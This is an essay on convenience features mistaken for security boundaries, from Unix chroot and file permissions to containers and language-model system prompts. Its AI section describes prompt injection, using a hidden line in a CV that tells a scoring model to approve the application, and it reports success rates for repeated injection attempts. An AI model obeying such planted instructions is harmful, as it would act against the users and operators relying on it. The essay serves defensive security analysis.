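# Convenience features mistaken for security boundaries, from chroot to system prompts

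## What a security boundary is

Designers put many restrictions in computer systems to prevent mistakes, with no attacker in mind. A bathroom door lock serves a similar purpose. It keeps people from walking in by accident, and a slot on the outside of the knob lets a parent with a coin reach a toddler who has locked himself in. A burglar could open the door the same way, which doesn't make the lock defective but does become a problem when someone relies on it to protect jewellery.

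Programmers have often built software features to organise work, prevent accidental mistakes or save effort. Other people noticed that these features restricted something and mistakenly came to rely on them against attackers. The older examples come from Unix, Windows and web browsers, and the recent ones from AI systems. A few terms make it possible to describe this error exactly.

A threat model specifies which attackers a system must withstand, what they want, what access they start with and what they can do. The bathroom lock is adequate if the threat model includes only absent-minded relatives, but not if it includes the burglar. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, recommends deciding which threats a system must withstand before designing it. The Air Force was worried about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate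 account who could write and run programs on a machine that also held other people's classified data. Guards and fences don't stop such a person, who is already inside.

Privilege is what the system lets a given user or program do. On Unix, the administrator account, root, has so much privilege that most permission checks do not restrain it. The kernel, the core of an operating system, checks and carries out every program's requests, and it depends on the hardware to keep ordinary programs from taking over its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version of this arrangement. The processor holds two numbers that mark out the memory open to the running program, and a circuit compares every memory reference with them. A bit in the processor records whether the running program may change those numbers. The bit is on for the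 supervisor program and off for all other programs. A user's program can turn it on only through an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor at a predetermined entry point.

The result is isolation: one program cannot read or change what belongs to another, except through channels that the system controls.

A security boundary is a separation between parties with different levels of trust that its makers intend to hold against a deliberate attacker, and whose breaks they repair as security faults. Of these conditions, an outsider can most easily check the one about repair. The phrase has no settled general meaning. The entry *Security boundary* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only the assessment of sources of random numbers. A software company's policy on what it will patch provides a working definition of the general idea.

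### Microsoft's criteria for Windows

Microsoft's security servicing criteria for Windows, first published in September 2018 and last revised in May 2026, define a security boundary as a "logical separation" between the code and data of domains that the system trusts to different degrees. They give the separation between the kernel and ordinary programs as the classic example. The criteria name ten boundaries and state what each is meant to prevent. A process without administrator rights must not be able to access or tamper with the kernel, and one user must not be able to access another's data without authorisation. A website must not be able to violate the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps one site's pages away from another's data. A guest virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, must not be able to access a neighbouring virtual machine.

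When someone reports a vulnerability, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft normally releases a security update or official guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month. If either answer is no, Microsoft considers the problem for the next version of Windows and by default releases nothing in the meantime, though it may make exceptions.

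Microsoft rates severity on a separate scale, from low to critical. A flaw that lets a guest virtual machine run code on its host is rated critical. One that lets a local user with few rights gain an administrator's rights is rated important, and one that stops a single application until the user restarts it is rated low.

When someone finds a way past a restriction in Windows, Microsoft may patch it within weeks or not at all, depending largely on how it classifies the restriction. Microsoft lists security features separately from security boundaries. A security feature builds on the boundaries to protect against one specific threat, and has no built-in limitation that Microsoft expects to defeat it. One example is BitLocker, which encrypts the disk so that a thief cannot read it while the machine is off. Microsoft intends to fix breaks in BitLocker just as it does for boundaries.

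Defence in depth refers to measures that make attacks harder but are not guaranteed to stop them. Microsoft lists sixteen, including the random placement of programs in memory, which forces attackers to guess addresses, and User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes. Microsoft does not issue security updates for bypasses of these measures by default, though it continues to improve many of them and pays researchers for some reports.

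Microsoft reasons that bypassing a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also have broken a real boundary or tricked a person into helping. That argument is sound as long as a real boundary stands behind the feature. If the feature is a customer's only protection, an attacker who bypasses it can reach the data.

Under the criteria, "components are not considered boundaries unless explicitly named as such." In 2019, Microsoft added a table of components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. It includes Windows Server Containers, which package applications separately but share one kernel. Microsoft tells customers whose tenants may be hostile to one another to use containers inside virtual machines instead. The table also includes the separation between an administrator and the kernel. An administrator can already switch off security features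 and uninstall updates, so a boundary there would protect very little.

A company that writes its own list of security boundaries can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Microsoft's severity scale partly addresses this problem with a category called "security assurance", which covers any feature that customers expect to protect them because Microsoft stated or implied that they could rely on it. A shortcoming in such a feature may lead Microsoft to publish an advisory. Under this definition, advertising can create an obligation that the engineers never took on. But Microsoft rates the category only moderate, and an advisory is a much weaker commitment than a standing promise to patch.

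Being on the list doesn't make a boundary strong, either. Attackers break listed boundaries, which is why updates are needed. How strong a restriction can be depends on how it works, and the standard account of that is much older than Windows.

### What an enforcer has to satisfy

Every restriction has an enforcer and a confined party. The enforcer is the component that decides whether an action is allowed and can stop it. The confined party is the program, user or model that the restriction is supposed to limit. Anderson found that the designers of the commercial systems of 1972 had assumed a friendly environment in which any violation would be an accident, and had built their controls to contain errors.

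A shared computer is not secure just because it must already protect itself and its users from buggy programs. Anderson (1972) rejects that inference in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. The systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attempts. A control that covers the common cases will catch most bugs, since they arise by accident, but an attacker looks for the case it does not cover.

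A long record of safe operation is weak evidence of security. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that normal use won't reveal a design error that opens an unwanted path, because normal users don't try improper paths. They accepted that features for preventing mistakes could make any breach likely to be deliberate, but held that it would be an error to credit a system that has only such features with any security. Hiring people to attack the system gives better evidence, but only if they succeed, which shows that there is a flaw. Anderson wrote that if they fail, the only conclusion is that the state of the system's security is unknown, though he added that none of the known teams had yet failed.

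Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor, in which a mechanism checks every request a program makes for data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the permissions as a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing, in each cell. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism.

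The check that enforces a security boundary must be tamper-proof, since it is worthless if the confined party can rewrite it. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard. The check must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

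Anderson applied the requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, which broke the rule that the check must always be invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the reference monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could verify. And several teams had already broken in, so it failed the requirement to resist tampering.

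Anderson acknowledged that a reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified its users, and on somebody guarding the building and the communication lines. Even a perfect monitor will give an intruder with a stolen password all the access the password's owner has.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the same experience into eight design principles, two of which apply directly to features that people mistake for boundaries. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are apt to forget it. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in between. Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. A break can still happen, but it does less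 damage, and fewer programs need to be audited. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a sign of potential trouble that calls for a careful look.

### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave, such as to discuss only the company's products. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons.

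An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, often many times in a row, for example to search the web, edit files or send email. A tool allowlist specifies the tools or commands an agent may use, often without asking the user first. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system, the browser or a virtual machine limits what code can reach, whether a person or a model wrote it.

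Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

Attackers used a similar method against databases, typing commands into form fields meant for names. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because instructions and data reach the model as a single sequence of tokens and current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between them. Training and labelling can make attacks less likely to work,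 but he advises accepting that some will, and using ordinary, deterministic software around the model to limit what it can do when they succeed.

A model that itself decides whether to comply with a request falls far short of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The attacker's words are part of the input from which it produces the decision. A modern model also consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody has come close to the complete analysis that Anderson wanted for a mechanism far smaller than GCOS III.

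### Repeated attempts

A memory check of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described gives the same answer to the same request every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a forbidden request and has to find a flaw in the design instead. Passwords are different because each guess has some chance of success. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough to stop a person typing guesses by hand, but a machine that tries a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second. A model's trained behaviour is closer to a password, because it usually blocks an attack but the attacker can try again.

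Suppose a control fails with probability p on each try. It holds on one try with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, it holds on all of n tries with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a control fails independently on 1% of attempts, it has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of stopping all of 100 attempts. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, which rises to 95% after 300 attempts. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 attempts, the control could fail only about once in ten thousand attempts. A 99% success rate is thus close to no protection against an attacker who can automate attempts, even though it sounds respectable for most software features.

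The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

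We would expect this shortfall at a hundred attempts if some situations are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in 5% of situations and never in the rest, so the average success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. Real tests fall between this case and the formula, so using a single average p can badly overstate how much repeated attempts help. Working backwards from the 63% success rate after a hundred attempts would instead underestimate the success rate of a single attempt, giving a p of 1% when the measured rate was nearly five times as high.

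Assuming that attempts are independent also understates the risk to the defender. A person who studies each failure and adjusts does better with every try, and once one attack works, other people can copy it. The formula gives only the chance of a first success, after which a second may be nearly certain.

A model has no single failure rate, because p depends on the setting and the attack. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, in tests on Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical screen, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the two-hundredth. Extra safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%. These numbers also go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September,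 the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. A better score lowers p but doesn't stop an attacker from trying again.

### Five questions

Whether a particular feature deserves the trust that people place in it comes down to five questions.

1. What was it built for? If the designers had accidents in mind, probably nobody searched for the deliberate way round. The original purpose does not settle the matter, however. Anderson thought that Multics, an operating system whose controls on memory did not come entirely from security concerns, was among the best starting points for a secure one.

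2. Against whom does it hold? The same restriction can stop a careless user and an ordinary program and do nothing about root. Microsoft promises to defend the Windows kernel against processes without administrator rights, and makes no such promise about administrators.

3. What enforces it, and can the confined party alter or persuade the enforcer? Alteration is Anderson's old worry about tampering. Persuasion hardly arose while the enforcer was a circuit comparing two numbers, but it does arise when a language model makes the decision.

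4. Is every route checked? One unchecked route is enough for an attacker, however well the makers have guarded the others.

5. Are breaks repaired as security faults? A published policy answers this best, and failing that, the makers' response to earlier reports. A yes is no proof of strength. A no means that on the day somebody publishes a way round the feature, the people who relied on it alone should not expect a patch.

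## chroot, a changed root directory taken for a jail

Unix arranges its files in a single tree of directories. The top of the tree is the root directory, written "/", which is different from root, the administrator account. chroot ("change root") is a system call, a request from a program to the kernel. It changes which directory one process, or running program, treats as the top of the tree. People have long used it to confine programs they distrust, but whether that works depends mostly on whether the program runs as root.

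To open /etc/passwd, the file that lists a system's accounts, the kernel starts at the root directory, finds the entry "etc", and looks up "passwd" in that directory. If a path doesn't begin with a slash, the kernel starts at the process's current working directory instead. The name ".." refers to the directory one level up, except in the root directory, where it refers to the root directory itself because nothing lies above it.

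The kernel keeps a separate pointer to the root directory for each process. In *chroot()*, a message to a Unix discussion group, Guy Harris (1983) explained that the call only sets this pointer, which the kernel's lookup routine then reads. If a process changes its root to /srv/web and then tries to open /etc/passwd, the kernel starts at /srv/web and looks for /srv/web/etc/passwd. The kernel does not follow ".." above /srv/web. Any process started by this one inherits the same root.

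The kernel stops a lookup from climbing above the new root directory, /srv/web, only when the lookup reaches that directory. A lookup that starts outside /srv/web can climb to the real top of the tree. So chroot confines a process only as long as the process cannot start a lookup from outside.

### What the call leaves alone

A process may still be able to reach files outside its new root directory after calling chroot. According to the current Linux manual page, *chroot(2)*, the call does not change the working directory, which may lie outside the new tree, and does not close files and directories that the process has already opened. A process can also gain a way out later if someone moves the directory it is working in out of the tree. The manual page says that chroot changes one ingredient of path lookup and "does nothing else", and it warns against using chroot for security.

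A process with a changed root can also connect to other machines as before, and it still shares its own machine with other users. Alan Watt (1983), in *Security*, proposed using chroot to hold guest users but warned that a separate file system is not a separate virtual machine. Guests would still compete with other users for processor time. The kernel would still number all processes in one series, so a guest with the same user number as someone outside could kill that person's programs. A later lecture slide, *Chroot*, adds that a confined program can fill the disk or probe the kernel's system calls for flaws.

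Most importantly, chroot does not take away any of root's powers. Only root can call it, and a process still running as root can call it again. Jake Edge (2007), in *What chroot() is really for* on the Linux news site LWN, points out that a second call replaces the first instead of nesting inside it. A root process can also escape in other ways, such as by mounting another file system or reading the raw disk.

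### A web server, first as an ordinary user and then as root

Suppose an administrator puts a web server in /srv/web, along with the website's pages and the few libraries the server needs. The server starts as root because only root may call chroot and Unix traditionally reserves the standard web port for root. It changes its root directory to /srv/web, moves its working directory inside the new tree, and then switches from root to an ordinary account.

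Now suppose a visitor finds a bug that makes the server return any file he names. A reader describes such a case in *Comments on "What chroot() is really for"*, the discussion under Edge's article. A script on Adobe's website accepted file names from visitors without checking them, and someone used it to fetch the password file. In our example, the kernel begins every lookup at /srv/web, so the visitor gets only what the administrator put there.

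A worse bug lets the visitor run his own code inside the server. He still can't call chroot, and he can't reach files beyond /srv/web unless the server left an outside directory open. But he can read and perhaps alter the website, attack other machines on the internal network, and look for a flaw in the kernel. He can also look in the tree for a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. If root owns the program and it has a bug, he may become root, and then he can escape the chroot.

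If the administrator had left the server running as root, the first bug would have had the same result, because the kernel looks up paths for a root process from the same pointer. But with the second bug, the visitor's code would have started with root's privileges and could simply have left the changed root directory. chroot contains a privileged program that makes a mistake with a file name, but not one that an attacker controls.

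### Where it came from

Bell Labs released chroot in 1979 with the 7th Edition of Unix. The *chdir(2)* page of the UNIX Programmer's Manual documented it alongside the call that changes the working directory, under the description "change default directory". Only the root user could call chroot, and the page gave no reason for having the call.

Many accounts credit chroot to a later inventor, Bill Joy. When Poul-Henning Kamp was writing about FreeBSD, a descendant of the Unix developed at Berkeley, Marshall Kirk McKusick told him that Joy had added chroot at Berkeley on 18 March 1982. McKusick's best guess was that Joy wanted to build a new version of the system using only the files in its own directory tree, and he remembered no other use from the early days. In *Whither chroot?*, the FreeBSD developer Warner Losh, blogging as bsdimp (2020), compared the surviving source code and found that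 Joy had only moved the function. Its body was the same two lines as in the 7th Edition, one checking that the caller is root and the other setting the pointer. In *svn commit*, Losh (2020) corrected FreeBSD's manual and recorded that McKusick agreed.

The correction changes the date and the inventor, but not McKusick's recollection of how people used the call at Berkeley. That recollection is still the best evidence that chroot began as a tool for building software, though it dates from some eighteen years later and describes people who had inherited the feature from Bell Labs.

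By 1983 Unix users were discussing chroot as a way to confine people. In the 7th Edition, a process could use ".." to climb above its new root, and Robert Miles (1983) wrote in *chroot()* that this was not "completely secure". Later systems from Bell Labs and Berkeley, including System III and 4.1BSD, prevented such escapes. Harris posted a fix for the older version and told readers that with it they could "feel free to use chroot()".

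In December 1986, a contributor who signed as csg judged in *Why doesn't uucico use chroot(2)?* that the "little bit of security" gained by confining uucico, the program that exchanged files between Unix machines, was not worth the trouble for most sites. An administrator would have to copy some of the files that needed protection into the confined tree and then keep the arrangement correct.

### The intruder in the Jail

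Early in 1991, an intruder tried to steal the password file from a gateway machine at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Bill Cheswick describes sending him a fake one and, for a while, imitating a slow, badly run computer by hand. Cheswick wanted to watch the intruder's keystrokes but had no spare machine to sacrifice, so he built a fake system inside a chroot environment and named it the "Jail", an early use of the word for chroot.

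Colleagues had told Cheswick that a chroot environment was not perfectly secure, but that escape would be very difficult if he left out compilers and certain other programs. He removed the tools that would have revealed other users and connections, and the files that gave access to the raw disks. The intruder entered the environment, looked for programs with security holes he knew, and apparently assumed the oddities were just how this machine was set up.

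Cheswick reports no escape from the Jail. But chroot did not restrict network access, and on 1 May the intruder used the Jail to probe computers elsewhere, though he broke into none of them from there. Only three of the hundred or so sites he attacked noticed and called. Cheswick shut the Jail down two days later at his management's request, and concluded that a chroot jail was "too hard to get right" in practice and "never quite secure". He recommended using a throwaway machine instead, monitored by a second computer whose network transmit wire had been cut.

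### The dispute of 2007

In September 2007, developers on the Linux kernel mailing list discussed a patch for the first of the footholds described above. If a process called chroot while its working directory was outside the new tree, the patch would have moved the working directory inside.

David Newall thought it was obvious that chroot existed mainly for security. Alan Cox (2007), in *Re: Chroot bug*, replied that he understood its purpose to be debugging and testing. Arjan van de Ven (2007), in the same thread, said that it let people keep different sets of libraries for testing or for running side by side, and that many Linux distributions used it to build their software. Newall accepted that the root user could escape in other ways, but argued that chroot itself should not be one of them. Cox replied that closing one escape route would not help while so many others remained open.

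Newall also pointed to the countless production servers that relied on chroot for security. He argued that a chroot that doesn't change the root is buggy, whatever its purpose. Cox (2007) replied that the call does change the root but doesn't guarantee that a process can't change it back, and that the Unix standards require this behavior. Later the same day, Cox (2007) wrote that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool", and that systems that had extended it into one, such as FreeBSD's jails, were quite different.

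Cox was right that the patch would not have confined the root user. His appeal to the standards was weaker, because the 2001 edition of POSIX, the main Unix standard, no longer included chroot. Edge gives a better reason for leaving the call alone, which is that many existing programs depended on how it worked. Other systems closed some of the escape routes. When a process changes its root a second time, macOS also moves its working directory, according to the System Calls Manual's *CHROOT(2)* page. "Never" also overstates the history, given how Unix programmers talked about the ".." hole in 1983.

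The administrators and programmers who commented on Edge's article mostly defended a different use of chroot, for services that don't run as root. One programmer listed well-known servers that used it, including OpenSSH and the name server BIND, and said it had limited the damage from serious attacks. His own services often ran in an empty directory, so nobody had to maintain a second set of files. He said he had not seen anyone claim that chroot was enough by itself.

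Another reader thought chroot was useful only to administrators who didn't trust their own file permissions. A third pointed out that every local user has to be able to read some files, such as /etc/passwd, but that this is no reason to let a server give them to strangers. The third had the better argument, since permissions on a shared file apply equally to a local user's program and to a web server that an outsider has taken over.

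Edge partly agrees with both camps. A service that does not run as root can be confined to its own subtree, even after an attacker takes it over, unless the attacker finds a way to gain more privileges. chroot is unsuitable for testing suspicious code, which might find such a way. Edge also noted that the system's update tools don't reach copies of programs inside the subtree, and concluded that it was probably safest not to use chroot for security at all. That conclusion seems too broad for a service that needs no copies.

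### What it took to confine root

FreeBSD's developers tightened chroot, for instance by making the call fail if the process still had a directory open. McKusick explains that this was not enough, because a confined process could still observe and interfere with processes outside. The developers therefore built a new facility, the jail, on top of chroot.

Kamp and Watson presented the design in *Jails* in 2000. They designed it for machines shared by parties who did not trust one another, most often customers of an internet service provider who each wanted to administer their own system. Each customer gets a root account whose powers apply only inside the jail. Processes in the jail cannot see or affect files, processes or network services outside it.

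To confine root in a jail, the developers had to review every place where the kernel gave root special treatment. FreeBSD 4.0 had about 260 such checks, and only about 35 of them allowed a jailed root. The kernel refused a jailed root by default, so a check that someone overlooked would still block it. The developers also changed the terminal driver so that two jails could not use the same virtual terminal, which closed a gap that Watt had noticed in 1983. The two lines of code that made up chroot had needed none of this work because they were never meant to confine root.

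Linux added its equivalent piece by piece. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the kernel otherwise shares among all processes, such as process numbers, network connections or mounts (the file systems attached to the directory tree). In the LWN discussion, the kernel developer Eric Biederman recommended the mount namespace for getting the effect of chroot without the escapes. He added that namespaces could improve security but that this wasn't their "primary point", so namespaces, like chroot, did not begin as a security boundary.

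The system call pivot_root works together with a mount namespace. While chroot leaves the old tree in place and changes where lookups start, pivot_root makes a different file system the root and moves the old one to a directory beneath it. A program can then detach the old file system, so there is no outside tree to climb into. Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* reports a later discussion in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called pivot_root a "better chroot than chroot" for containment. He thought it was basically impossible to make chroot escape-proof if root is inside, though chroot could still be one small part of a larger design.

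### Containers and the shared kernel

A container is that larger design. It packages a program with the files it needs and runs the program in its own namespaces, usually with limits on memory and processor time, fewer privileges for its root account and a filter on system calls. Containers start quickly and use little memory because they share the machine's kernel.

The shared kernel is also why people still dispute whether a container is a security boundary. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a program in a container can call on much of it. One serious flaw in that code may let the program escape the container, however carefully the administrator has set up the namespaces. The kernel is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole enforcer.

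By contrast, the makers of container software do treat escapes as security faults and fix them. In January 2024 the maintainers of runc, the program that starts most Linux containers, released a fix for the vulnerability CVE-2024-21626. runc had left a directory on the host open, and a container could start with its working directory there. chroot can also leave a program with an open directory or a working directory outside its new root, but runc's makers had promised to confine the program and chroot's had not.

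Microsoft does not count Windows Server Containers as a security boundary, and its *container security* page applies the same judgement to Linux containers. The company still commits to patching escapes from every type of Windows container. It also notes that the normal Windows protections continue to apply to a program that runs in a container under an unprivileged account. As with chroot, much of the protection depends on which account the confined program runs under.

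Microsoft Azure's *Security for Windows containers using Hyper-V Isolation* (2020) explains that Hyper-V isolation, which runs containers inside virtual machines, effectively gives each container its own kernel, with the hardware helping to keep them apart. Azure's web-hosting service uses it and also dedicates the underlying virtual machine to a single customer. An attacker who breaks the kernel inside one container must still break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. A company whose containers run only its own programs may reasonably decide it doesn't need the extra layer. The same choice arises for code that AI agents run.

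### The sudo flaw of 2025

chroot can also help an attacker, if he gets to choose the new root directory for a program more powerful than himself. John Mashey (1983), in *chroot()*, gave this as the reason for restricting the call to root. Privileged programs trust certain files, such as /etc/passwd, because of where they are in the tree. An ordinary user who could move the top of the tree could supply counterfeits.

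Administrators use sudo to let chosen users run chosen commands as root, under rules in the sudoers file. Todd Miller's *sudo 1.9.3 released* (2020) announced an option to run a command under a changed root directory. From version 1.9.14, sudo changed its root to the directory the user named while still checking whether the rules allowed the command. Because sudo runs as root, a user could put a fake configuration file in that directory and make sudo load their own code with root privileges.

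Rich Mirch of the security firm Stratascale reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32463. According to the fixed version's release notes, reproduced in FreeBSD's vulnerability database, an attacker could run any command as root without being listed in the sudoers file. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* lists versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 as affected and warns of reported attacks.

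The kernel's chroot had worked as documented. The fault was in sudo, which made a call reserved for root on behalf of a user it had not yet approved. In version 1.9.17p1, sudo's maintainers reverted the change from 1.9.14, marked the chroot option as deprecated and announced that a future release would remove it. They explained that supporting a user-chosen root directory was error-prone and that few people seemed to use the option.

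## File permissions, which separate users but not programs

Unlike chroot, Unix file permissions were designed for security. They let people who shared a computer protect their files from one another, and they still do that well. The mistake is to rely on them to stop a hostile program that the file's owner runs.

Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. The bits form three sets, for the owner, for members of the group and for everyone else. In each set, one bit allows reading, one writing and one running the file as a program. Every process has the ID number of the user it acts for. When it tries to open a file, the kernel compares this number with the owner's. If they match, the kernel applies only the owner's bits. If they differ, it applies the group's bits to a process that belongs to the group, and the last set to any other process. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*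 gives the current rules.

The kernel stops at the first match, so an owner who has removed his own read permission can't read the file even when other users can, though he can give himself the permission back. On a directory, the execute bit allows a process to look up names, and the write bit allows it to create and delete files. So someone who can write to a directory can usually delete a file in it, even one he can't read.

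On a traditional Unix system, file permissions do not apply to root. In *On the Security of UNIX* (1977), Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, called the mere notion of such a user a theoretical, "and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". Linux has since divided root's privileges into parts, so an administrator can, for example, let a backup program read every file without letting it change any.

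### The set-user-ID bit

Some programs need access that the people running them should not have. Ritchie's example is a game that records its players' scores. The game has to write to the score file, but a player who could edit that file could give himself the top score. The set-user-ID bit solves this problem by making the kernel run a program with the ID of the program file's owner instead of the ID of the person who started it. The game can then update a score file that the player's other programs can't change.

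Ritchie invented the setuid bit in 1973, according to a lecture by Steven Bellovin (2016), who calls it a major step towards least privilege and a serious risk if used improperly. The patent, Ritchie's *Protection of data file contents* (1979), describes it as one more access control bit on each executable file. Ritchie's 1977 paper illustrates the risk with an early mail program that ran as root so that it could deliver to people who had closed their directories to others. The program did not check whether the sender was allowed to read the file he was sending, so anyone could mail himself someone else's private file.

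### What the designers claimed

Ritchie wrote that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". It had almost no defence against a user who filled the disk or started too many large jobs. This weakness had rarely caused trouble at Bell Labs, but he noted that he and his colleagues had not faced malicious users.

Ritchie thought much better of the protection against unauthorised reading and destruction of files, which he considered "(almost) adequate theoretically". The remaining problems lay mostly in careless use. For instance, nearly every Unix command had traditionally created files that anyone could read and overwrite, though by 1977 users could choose a stricter default. Lettieri (2023), in *Notes on “On the Security of UNIX” by D. M. Ritchie*, judges that most of the paper still holds in some form.

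Ritchie's confidence was reasonable for the adversary he had in mind, another person with an account on the same machine. The kernel enforces the check, and an ordinary user's program cannot alter or override it. Microsoft lists the equivalent separation between Windows users as a security boundary.

But Ritchie also wrote that making files inaccessible to other users was "largely sufficient" to keep them private and intact. He came close to seeing why it might not be when he discussed encryption. He warned that a user who encrypts a secret file is trusting the administrator not to have installed a version of the encryption program that saves every password. The user places the same kind of trust in every program they run, including those that have no reason to handle the file.

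### A private key on a shared server

SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, can identify a user by a private key, a file that works much like a password. Suppose Nora keeps her key on a university server and sets the permissions so that only she can read it. If Tom, who has an account on the same server, tries to open the file, the kernel refuses because his ID doesn't match Nora's and the permission bits for the group and for everyone else don't allow reading. It will refuse every program Tom starts, because they all carry his ID. To get the key, he needs a flaw in the system, root's privileges or help from Nora.

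Nora then downloads a game and runs it. A program inherits its user ID from the shell that starts it, so the game runs with Nora's. The kernel sees that this ID matches the key's owner and lets the game read the key. Nora can't use the nine bits to give SSH access to the key while denying it to the game, since both programs run as Nora.

On a laptop that only Nora uses, there is no other person like Tom to keep out. The permissions still keep out system services that run under other accounts, but the programs most likely to steal the key are the ones she installs herself.

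### The Trojan horse

Access control is discretionary when users decide who may use their files, as they do with Unix permissions. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), published by the US National Computer Security Center, identifies a "fundamental flaw" in discretionary access control. The system considers only the user's identity, and on most systems every program a user runs has all of that user's rights.

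In Jordan's example, Doe has a sensitive file that only he may read. Drake makes one of his own files writable by Doe's programs, then writes a useful utility with hidden code that copies Doe's file into Drake's. Doe runs the utility on Drake's recommendation and notices nothing wrong. Drake now has the data, and no program has violated a permission. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. Jordan concluded that discretionary controls restrain only the "honest" user, who might otherwise browse through other people's files or damage them by accident, and that elaborate discretionary controls could give "illusory security".

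The guide's remedy is mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users can't override. Suppose the system labels Doe's file and all his programs as sensitive, labels Drake's file as non-sensitive, and forbids sensitive programs to write to non-sensitive files. The Trojan horse can still read Doe's file but can't copy it to Drake's. But this rule only prevents leaks. The Trojan horse could still delete Doe's file, because both are labeled sensitive.

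### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its access without being hostile. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. So that the compiler could save these statistics, the company let it write to any file in the compiler's directory. That directory also held the company's billing records.

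Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. He didn't have permission to write to it, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but saw no good rule for it to follow. Some users might have a legitimate reason to write to that directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. The code for writing debugging output had also been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

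Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that programs can't forge and that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it.

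Capabilities would limit a Trojan horse too, since it could access only what its user gave it access to. But Jordan pointed out that users can pass capabilities on, which makes it hard to find out who has access to a file or to withdraw that access.

On Unix, any set-user-ID program can become a confused deputy, because it uses its owner's authority on behalf of whoever runs it. Ritchie's mail program was one, and so was sudo in the 2025 flaw.

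### Giving programs their own limits

Android uses Unix permissions but assigns user IDs to apps instead of people. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, each app gets its own ID, so the kernel separates two apps the same way it separates two users. On a properly configured phone, an app generally has to compromise the kernel to escape its sandbox.

Each app still owned its files, though, and could open them to every other app, which made those files a common target for malware. Android's developers therefore added mandatory controls. From version 5.0, these separated apps from the system, but all third-party apps shared one label. Since version 9, apps built for that version or later have had individual labels and can no longer make their data accessible to every other app.

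The controls come from SELinux, a Linux extension that the US National Security Agency created. Loscocco and Smalley argued in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* that ordinary permissions provide no protection against malicious software, for the same reason Jordan gave. SELinux labels every process and file, and the kernel checks each access against a central policy as well as the permission bits. The policy can take into account what a program is for, so an administrator can limit a web server to the website's data. Somebody has to write that policy, and starting from nothing was so complex that the agency paid a contractor for an example configuration.

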